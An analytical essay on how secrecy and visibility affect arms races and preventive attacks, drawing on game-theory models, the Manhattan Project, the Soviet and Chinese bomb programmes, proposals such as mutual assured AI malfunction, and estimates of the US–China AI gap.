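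Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model by contrasting the missile race, in which Soviet secrecy hid a large gap and the United States built fast, with South Africa's nuclear programme. South Africa assembled its first weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, but its secrecy did not set off a race. These cases fit the model loosely at best. The American missile build-up had several causes besides fear of a gap, and the superpowers that worried about South Africa already had large arsenals, so they were not in a race with it that secrecy could have sped up.

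### When the trailing side gives up

The trailing side also reacts to what it can see. Economists have studied this in patent races, where firms compete for a prize that only the winner gets. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 10. A firm that knows it has a 5% chance of winning will drop out, and the leader can then slow down. If neither firm can see the other, the trailing one may think its chance is 20%, stay in, and keep the leader working hard.

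Because of this discouragement effect, a leader may want to show how far ahead it is. Ding cites two 2026 papers on whether to disclose progress. Kocourek and Kováč work out when news of progress leads a rival to stop its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that discourage rivals but also encourage them by proving that the technology is possible. They find that firms announce these milestones when the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

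The one-shot models leave out a disadvantage of visibility for a trailing state that still hopes to win. A leader that can see its rival's every move can go slowly and speed up only when the rival does. If the trailing state can hide how fast it is improving, it may catch up before the leader reacts. That state might benefit from showing that its current level is low while hiding its rate of improvement.

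States may also be slower to give up than firms. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a trailing state holds back from using a risky technology if enmity is moderate or the state isn't very capable. If the two states are bitter rivals and the gap between them is smaller, the trailing state may risk using the technology before learning to do so safely. The players who fell behind in the experiment didn't give up either, but they lost nothing by staying in.

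Emery-Xu and colleagues think visible gaps help explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the nuclear race despite having the technical ability to build weapons. But those countries also got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and risked punishment if they tried to build a bomb. A state has less reason to concede if it can't expect much in return.

### Stopping when news travels slowly

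In these models each state makes one decision about safety. Real competitors can also watch each other and decide when to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm with better technology earns more and takes profits from its rival. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model might also apply to states.

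If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that reaches this point can safely stop, because its rival will see this and stop too.

Suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls further behind and still faces the risk created by the other firm. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

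In one of the paper's examples, both firms stopping now is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period, racing forever is worth 1.18 times that profit, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74 times. Stopping first is better than an endless race unless the rival takes more than 15 periods on average to notice. A disaster takes only one period on average if both firms keep racing, so opacity would have to be extreme to sustain the race in this example. The rival must notice sooner for stopping first to be better if firms are less patient, development is more profitable, or a disaster is less likely.

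Faster news can also backfire when firms distrust each other. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. It can stop now and hope its rival does too, or keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof is dangerous, so it can be an equilibrium for both firms to stop immediately. Faster news makes waiting safer, so both may wait for the other to stop first, in which case neither stops.

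With the same numbers and only an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, both firms stopping at once is a possible equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost immediately. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse if it leaves the average delay above 0.56 periods.

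### Hidden internal models and the pace of a race

A competitor may also have AI models that it hasn't released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two firms can hold back when each sees the other's internal models only after a delay. The firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below one. Disaster is possible only if the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms are "pacing" if both develop AI at speed *g*.

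A firm that secretly exceeds the agreed pace can race for the delay *L* before its rival reacts. By then it is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead, and it keeps this lead if both race at full speed from then on. Keeping models hidden for longer therefore makes cheating more tempting.

The longest delay at which pacing still holds depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. The table uses the paper's formulas and one of its sets of example values for profits and discounting, with safety research at half of full speed. For simplicity, it assumes that the risk is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. The time units are arbitrary, so the delays can't be converted into months.

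| Disaster rate per period | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

Hiding models matters only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, the firms race even when they can see each other's models, and if it is high enough, each holds back for its own sake. In between, both could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models before release.

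These results don't transfer directly to a trailing state, because in both papers the two firms have the same profit functions, and the analysis of hidden models starts from a tie that both firms know about. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* considers a visible gap, but without hidden models. In one equilibrium, the trailing firm races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down to let it. After that, both firms keep pace with safety research.

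This would be very good for the trailing firm, which would draw level without outrunning the leader. But the leader has to believe that its rival will slow down once they are level. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival races forever gets 0.3396 times its current profit, compared with 0.3448 times if it races immediately.

A leader that can't see the trailing firm can't tell when they are level or whether its rival has overtaken it. The leader would probably be less willing to slow down, although Fudenberg and Koh don't model this case. If so, opacity could deprive the trailing state of its best chance of catching up peacefully.

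### The race against a German bomb

In the Allied atomic project, the leader couldn't see that it was ahead. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, so refugee scientists in Britain and the United States feared that it would build a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

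At first nobody knew how hard an atomic bomb would be to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a rise in decisiveness, because it was now clearer that more effort would bring results. The United States vastly increased its spending on the Manhattan Project, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944.

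In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued to work on reactors, but on a small scale. The Allies didn't know this, and were racing hard against a rival that had largely dropped out. Ordinary wartime secrecy and the reputation of Germany's scientists were enough to mislead them, even though Germany wasn't trying to look stronger than it was.

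In late 1943 Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission to find out what the Germans had achieved. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Europe and reached Strasbourg in November 1944, where they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Germany's leading nuclear physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb and hadn't even built a working reactor. The mission confirmed this in the spring of 1945, when it captured an unfinished German reactor at Haigerloch and several of the scientists.

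The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States continued its own project and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

One reason is that Germany was no longer the only target. In September 1944, before the mission reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some American officials also thought the bomb would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union, the rival whose progress the United States could not see when it decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that the United States wouldn't have to use its bomb now that Germany didn't have one. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon,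 it would use it.

Another reason is that most of the expensive work was already done. Suppose a bomb costs 100 to develop and is worth 80 as protection against Germany and 30 for other purposes. A government that fears a German bomb will start the project, because the bomb is worth 110 in total, but it wouldn't start if it knew there would be no German bomb, because its own would then be worth only 30. Once it has spent 90, though, finishing costs only 10. If it then learns that Germany has dropped out, it will still finish, because 30 is more than 10 even if it ignores the money already spent.

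The case therefore only partly fits the models. Hiding the gap made the leader race harder, as the models predict for a distant rival. But in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that is past the stopping point will stop if it learns that its rival has stopped. The Allies kept going after they learned, more than two years late, that Germany had largely dropped out. The model has only two competitors, so it has no equivalent of Japan or the Soviet Union to give the leader another reason to finish.

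The case is also weaker evidence about safety than about speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans put development before safety partly because they were uncertain about German progress. Their example is the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had made this look very unlikely before the test, but some physicists were still worried. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the Americans accepted whatever risk remained. In a draft of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

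The Manhattan Project would probably have moved more slowly, even if it hadn't stopped, had the Allies known in 1942 that Germany was not close to a bomb. Fear of Germany was the main argument for moving fast, and it was why many of the scientists had joined. But the United States was already at war with Japan, which could have been reason enough to continue. Einstein's regret isn't much evidence of what the Allies would have done, because he didn't work on the project.

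A trailing state that wants to calm a leader by showing its weakness should therefore do so before the leader has paid for most of its programme. That may be hard because the trailing state may not yet know it is behind. The captured German physicists had thought they were ahead, and when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, some of them at first refused to believe it.

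## Whether secrecy prevents or invites preventive action

A leading state that fears a rival's progress can speed up its own programme or use force or sabotage to stop the rival's. Using force or sabotage in this way is preventive action, which a state may consider even when it is in no danger today. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it expects the other side to attack at any moment.

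A leading state that knows little about its rival's programme might attack one that was years from success, or didn't exist, and suffer the consequences for no benefit. Or it might wait for better evidence and find that the rival has already finished.

### Striking too early or waiting too long

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state that can invest in nuclear weapons over time and another that sees its efforts imperfectly. If the two haven't made a deal to stop the programme, the observing state attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. Luck matters a lot, because progress comes at unpredictable times and the observer learns of it after unpredictable delays. The observer may be surprised by a finished weapon, or fight a war over a weapon that was never close to completion. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and the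 intelligence estimates of it, explain most of the historical dealings between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them.

It might seem that a dim view should always make the leader strike sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike costs the leader 40, a rival bomb costs it 100, and each year there is a 30% chance that the programme collapses by itself. Let *q* be the chance that the rival finishes in the coming year. If the leader waits a year and then strikes if it still has to, its expected loss is

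100*q* + 40(0.7 − *q*).

This is below 40, the loss from striking now, as long as *q* is below 20%. Now suppose the leader reviews its decision once a year, and its best guess is that the bomb is four years away. It strikes after three years whether the standard deviation of its estimate is one year or three. But if secrecy raises the standard deviation from one year to three, a programme that hasn't collapsed has a 31% chance of having produced a bomb by then, up from 16%.

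The result changes if the leader loses only 14 by striking, since it then tolerates a yearly risk of only about 5%. With the sharp estimate it waits two years, but with the blurred one it strikes immediately, because the rival already has a 7% chance of finishing within the year. Secrecy therefore protects the trailing state when the leader would lose a lot by striking, but endangers it when the leader would lose little.

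Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring, or measures that slow a nuclear programme, can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a leading state that trusts its monitoring has less need to make concessions for an early deal, and a rival that hasn't been offered a deal has more reason to start a programme.

### Hidden investment and the temptation to finish in secret

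In Debs and Monteiro's model (*Known Unknowns*, 2014), if the leader is ready to attack and can see everything its rival does, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from investing in a weapon, and there is peace. When the leader might miss the investment, the rival is tempted to invest in the hope of finishing the weapon before the leader notices.

Suppose that the trailing state values a finished weapon at 50, would lose 10 by running the programme, and would lose another 40 in a preventive war. If the leader always noticed the programme and attacked, the trailing state would lose 50 by trying. If the leader noticed less than 44% of the time, the trailing state would gain on average by trying. The leader can work this out too. When it sees nothing, it can't tell a rival that has held back from one whose programme it has missed, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. It can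 then end up attacking a state that built nothing, as Debs and Monteiro think happened with Iraq in 2003.

In this account, secrecy hurts the trailing state even if it has nothing to hide, because the leader knows that state could be hiding something.

### When poor intelligence makes the leader more aggressive

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that specifies how accurate the leader's intelligence is. The trailing state either secretly builds a bomb or doesn't. If it hasn't built one, it can open its facilities to prove it. Some states would tolerate this, but others would rather be attacked, because opening up would humiliate them at home or expose them to other enemies. The leader doesn't know which kind it faces. Its intelligence service reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right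 with a known probability.

The leader's best outcome is to leave alone a rival that has no bomb. Its second best is to destroy a bomb that exists, and its third is to attack a rival that turns out not to have one. The worst outcome is to leave a rival with a bomb.

In the paper's example, the trailing state gets a payoff of 1 if it has a bomb and escapes attack, 0.15 if it has no bomb and the leader leaves it alone, 0.1 if the leader attacks it by mistake, and 0 if the leader destroys its bomb. The example assumes that nine in ten possible rivals would never open up and that intelligence is right 80% of the time. The other columns below apply the paper's formulas to worse and better intelligence.

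| | Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival builds a bomb | 57% | 74% | 6% |
| Chance of attack after a "no bomb" report | 73% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Chance of attack on a rival that has no bomb but refuses inspection | 84% | 50% | 4% |
| Overall chance of attack | 78% | 73% | 9% |
| Payoff of a rival that will never open up | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.148 |

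In the middle column, the leader attacks 37.5% of the time even when the rival has no bomb and the spies correctly report that it has none. The leader knows that a rival facing mediocre intelligence has a strong incentive to build, so one "no bomb" report doesn't reassure it much. The occasional attack after such a report also makes building less attractive.

Once the leader's intelligence is right more than about 86% of the time, the trailing state rarely builds a bomb, so the leader suspects that a "bomb" report is a false alarm. The leader never attacks after a "no bomb" report and sometimes holds back even after a "bomb" report. The trailing state also does better, and Jelnov and colleagues point out that it could gain by improving the leader's intelligence, for example by leaking true information, if leaks hurt it less than open inspection would.

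The aggressive result depends on how badly the trailing state wants the bomb. If that state were nearly as content without the bomb as with it, the leader would never attack after a "no bomb" report, however poor the leader's intelligence. The quality of that intelligence is also fixed in the model, so the trailing state can't choose how much to hide.

### Why the models disagree

These results differ from the case for deterrence by doubt because the models assume leaders with different aims. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the opportunistic leader wants to attack an unarmed rival but fears an armed one, so doubt about whether the rival is armed can restrain it. The leader in Jelnov and colleagues' model wants to attack a rival that has a bomb or is about to get one, and would rather leave an unarmed rival alone, so the same doubt gives it a reason to attack.

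Secrecy can deter or invite preventive action at different stages of a programme. It protects the trailing state if the leading state thinks it may already be too late to attack safely. If the leading state thinks there is still time, secrecy makes stopping the programme seem urgent.

The models also differ on how better intelligence affects the trailing state's decision to build. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a well-informed leader deters building. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, very good intelligence also deters building, but raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% makes building more likely because the leader attacks less often after a "no bomb" report. In Bas and Coe's model, the leader can watch for years and negotiate in the meantime, so good monitoring can make the leader more patient. A trailing state can't count on either effect unless it knows roughly how good the leader's intelligence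 is.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

Talk of stopping a Soviet bomb by force began almost as soon as the Second World War ended. In January 1946 Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that wasn't a firm ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control.

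None of this became policy. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by marching into western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the offensive alone wouldn't make Moscow surrender.

Washington also thought it had time. In July 1949 the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The estimate was wrong partly because Americans thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and didn't know how much it had found in Central Asia and was taking from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies had also saved Soviet scientists time by giving them the American design.

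The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive particles. The detection programme was new, and analysts needed about two weeks to convince themselves and a panel of outside scientists that the particles came from a bomb. On 20 September, when that work was almost complete, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

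President Truman announced the Soviet atomic explosion on 23 September. Two days later the Soviet news agency TASS suggested that foreigners had noticed construction blasting, and said Moscow had possessed the secret of the atomic bomb since 1947. Moscow thus claimed two years of nuclear strength without confirming the test. It had good reason to be vague, since it had tested only one device and had almost no stockpile. A state in this position has alarmed its rival but still can't do much to retaliate if attacked.

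### What secrecy protected and what surprise provoked

Secrecy probably helped Moscow before its first nuclear test, though less than it seems. Under Bas and Coe's model, a leading state that expects its rival to have a bomb in 1953 has no reason to strike in 1948. Soviet secrecy also left American planners with a patchy idea of where the main plants were, and they relied heavily on old German aerial photographs to map Soviet targets.

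But an accurate estimate probably wouldn't have led to an attack. Truman had few bombs, poor targets and a vulnerable western Europe to consider, and most Americans would have seen an unprovoked attack as an outrage. Secrecy could have prevented an attack only if Truman was tempted to launch one, and there is little sign that he was. It more clearly helped Moscow by reducing the pressure on the United States to hurry its own nuclear programme, because Washington expected to keep its monopoly for several more years.

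That benefit ended abruptly. Within two weeks of Truman's announcement, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. In late October the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. The military chiefs wanted to find out whether the weapon was possible, and thought it would be intolerable for Moscow alone to have it.

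On 31 January 1950 Truman met for a few minutes with his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build it and, when told they could, replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Two days later British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow, and in March Truman approved a larger effort.

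The surprise therefore affected when Truman made the decision, and probably his mood in making it. It is harder to say that secrecy caused the decision. American scientists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942, and Truman asked what Soviet scientists could do, which openness about the first bomb would not have changed. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, and seeing that work would have given Washington a stronger reason to go ahead.

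Other reactions also had mixed causes. In October 1949 Truman approved an expansion of atomic bomb production, but military planners had asked for it before the Soviet test. NSC 68, a policy review completed in April 1950, called for a large military build-up and forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. The Korean War, which began that June, did more than the review to persuade Congress to fund the build-up.

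Americans talked most openly about preventive war after the Soviet test, when they knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb but still thought it had only a few. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war, as NSC 68 had done.

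### China, 1961–1964

The United States saw much more of the Chinese programme. In December 1960 American intelligence estimated that China would probably test a bomb in 1963, though possibly a year earlier or later. Satellites photographed Chinese nuclear sites, and from 1962 Taiwanese pilots flew U-2 spy planes over the mainland. The Americans knew of a uranium plant at Lanzhou and suspected that a plant at Baotou was meant to produce plutonium. By the summer of 1964 they also knew of a test site at Lop Nur in the western desert.

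This better view made an attack easier to plan, and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied one seriously. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. The options included conventional air strikes, sabotage by agents or by teams from Taiwan, and joint action with Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A separate proposal in 1961 was to help India test a bomb first, so that a Chinese test would seem less impressive.

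Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1963 and 1964 that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power much, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would have good reason to be cautious. He also thought that an attack might delay the programme by only a few years, and that the United States couldn't be sure it had found all the important facilities. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation.

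US analysts still misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test. On 26 August they estimated that the Lop Nur site could be ready in about two months, but they thought a test unlikely before the end of the year because China didn't seem to have enough plutonium. China tested on 16 October, using uranium instead. Even so, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned the public in September that a test might be coming, so it caused much less of a shock than the first Soviet test.

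The two cases suggest that visibility had less effect on the decision whether to attack than the leader's view of what the bomb would change. The Soviet programme was hard to observe and the Chinese programme fairly easy, and the United States attacked neither. But China's visibility gave American planners targets, which the Soviet Union had largely denied them, and a leader more worried about China might have ordered strikes on them. It also helped those who opposed an attack, because they could point to how small and slow the programme was.

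China faced another threat in 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one. Moscow didn't attack, and Beijing agreed to talks. Historians still disagree about whether the threat was serious.

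### Threatening to disable AI projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states could keep one another in check by threatening preventive action. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, through anything from covert interference to physical attack. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

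MAIM depends on states being able to see each other's AI projects. A state can't threaten to stop a bid for dominance that it doesn't notice, and a state that is holding back needs some way to show it. The proposal therefore calls for transparency into data centers and clear warnings about what would trigger each step of escalation. A state that hid its projects would weaken the arrangement, and its rivals might treat the secrecy itself as a sign of cheating.

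Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, replied the same year in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack isn't credible. He also argues that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would then watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to act on ambiguous signs.

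The objection about credibility applies most strongly to open attacks. Covert sabotage needs fewer resources and is easier to deny, so a state might be more willing to try it. In the earlier worked example, a leader that stood to lose little by striking acted at once when it couldn't see its rival clearly, but would have waited two years if it could. If a leader expects to lose little through sabotage, poor visibility may therefore lead to more of it. But sabotage would usually only delay a project, and the victim might retaliate or hide its work better. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence, but expect it to slow AI development more than stop it.

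A game theory paper supports the worry that sabotage would become routine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In its model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Because the model assumes rational players and particular payoffs rather than simulating real governments, its results don't show how likely sabotage is.

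### Is a slow, uncertain transition safer?

Whether secrecy prevents or invites an attack depends largely on whether a moment will come when a state sees attacking as its last chance. Mazarr expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, in which case no single advance would give one side a decisive advantage. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think such a moment was close, and that Chinese experts cared as much about applying AI as about having the best model.

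Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks a long period of ambiguity is the main danger. States that don't know how close a rival is may assume the worst, as she thinks Washington and Moscow did between 1945 and 1962. She would prefer faster development that rivals can observe, with published test results, data centers' power use and other signs revealing each state's capabilities. She admits that a state could lose by opening up alone, and that China might prefer secrecy.

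Kreps's Cold War example supports only part of her argument. Soviet secrecy did feed American fears, but the decision not to attack China's nuclear programme rested on a judgement of how much harm a bomb could do, and better observation of AI programmes wouldn't settle how much harm AI could do. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long. A shorter transition gives leaders fewer chances to misjudge each other, but also less time to check an alarming report before acting on it.

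AI is also harder to count than missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so two states may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Hidden cyberattacks could make this worse, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised. The same paper reports reasons to doubt that AI would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erode any lead.

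*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a RAND abstract that an Argentine military faculty circulated under this Spanish title, describes two opposite effects of uncertainty. Not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but leaders may be reluctant to take great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

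### Who would attack whom?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. One important variable is what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI noted in its discussion of the paper that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so telling policymakers how important AI could be might increase the danger.

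Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely, but that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the study under another title, contains both judgements too. If both are right, the trailing state should worry most about the period when the leader has AGI and it does not. Its secrecy would then resemble Moscow's in the late 1940s. Hiding its progress might keep the leader from thinking its monopoly is about to end, or might make the leader suspect that the end is closer than it is.

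But a trailing state may fear the leader more than the leader fears it, because the leader is closer to a capability that could leave its rivals helpless. MAIM is largely a threat by trailing states that won't accept a large disadvantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also start from the risk that foreign governments will attack the United States to stop it from getting a decisive advantage. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict and Burdette and colleagues at the other.

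Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a trailing state that is uncertain. To justify an attack, it would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the trailing state's survival. If it thinks each of these is 50% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%, and modest reassurance about American intentions might be enough to prevent an attack. Reassurance would be much harder if the advantage were certain. A country that expects to suffer for breaking a promise today may no longer expect to once it is far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in charge.

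The trailing state's beliefs also depend on how well it can see the leader. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely, because it has capable spies and American projects probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. But the paper also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore see American progress clearly and still not find it threatening enough to attack.

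The leader's view of the trailing state matters less when the trailing state is the one deciding whether to attack. Secrecy could still help the trailing state by hiding its preparations for sabotage and how far behind it has fallen. A leader that thinks its rival is desperate has more reason to expect sabotage and to guard against it or act first.

The United States and China have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union before 1949 or China before 1964, so an open attack on either would risk nuclear retaliation whatever the state of its AI. Doubt about what AI either country is hiding therefore adds little protection against a full-scale war. It matters more for covert sabotage, because a state is unlikely to start a nuclear war over damage to a data center that it can't confidently blame on anyone.

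Some analysts propose making attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to limit the pace of AI progress. Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system while learning as much as possible about China's. Each measure makes sense for a single state, but if both states hide and disperse their projects, each will find it harder to track the other's progress.

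## What the United States and China can see of each other's AI

China trails the United States in AI. At the end of 2026, most estimates put China's best released models four to nine months behind, and its compute at a ninth to a seventh of America's. Chinese companies publish many of their best models but reveal little about their chips and computing power, while American companies announce huge data centers but may keep their best models to themselves for months.

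### How many months behind?

The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had published its own test results, in which the model matched American models that were only two months old.

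CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated these abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same ability as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

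In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a June model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, to an American model from the previous December, a gap of six months. This doesn't necessarily mean that China had narrowed the gap by two months since the spring, because the July tests left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

Other estimates use different tests or compare different groups of models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Some studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The Decoder reports such an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?* bases another on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The writer Dan Wang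 gives a range without stating a method in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023, before July 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 |
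| The Decoder, citing AISI | By July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| Hoover Institution | November 2026 | Leading American and Chinese laboratories | 6–9 |

Test scores can make China look closer to the United States. In July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which concluded in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

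A percentage gap between two models' scores doesn't convert into a lead in months. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found the best American model only 1.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the leading model's rating is 1,400, its lead is 24 points, which means users prefer its answer about 53% of the time. Many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of which model is better at research or hacking.

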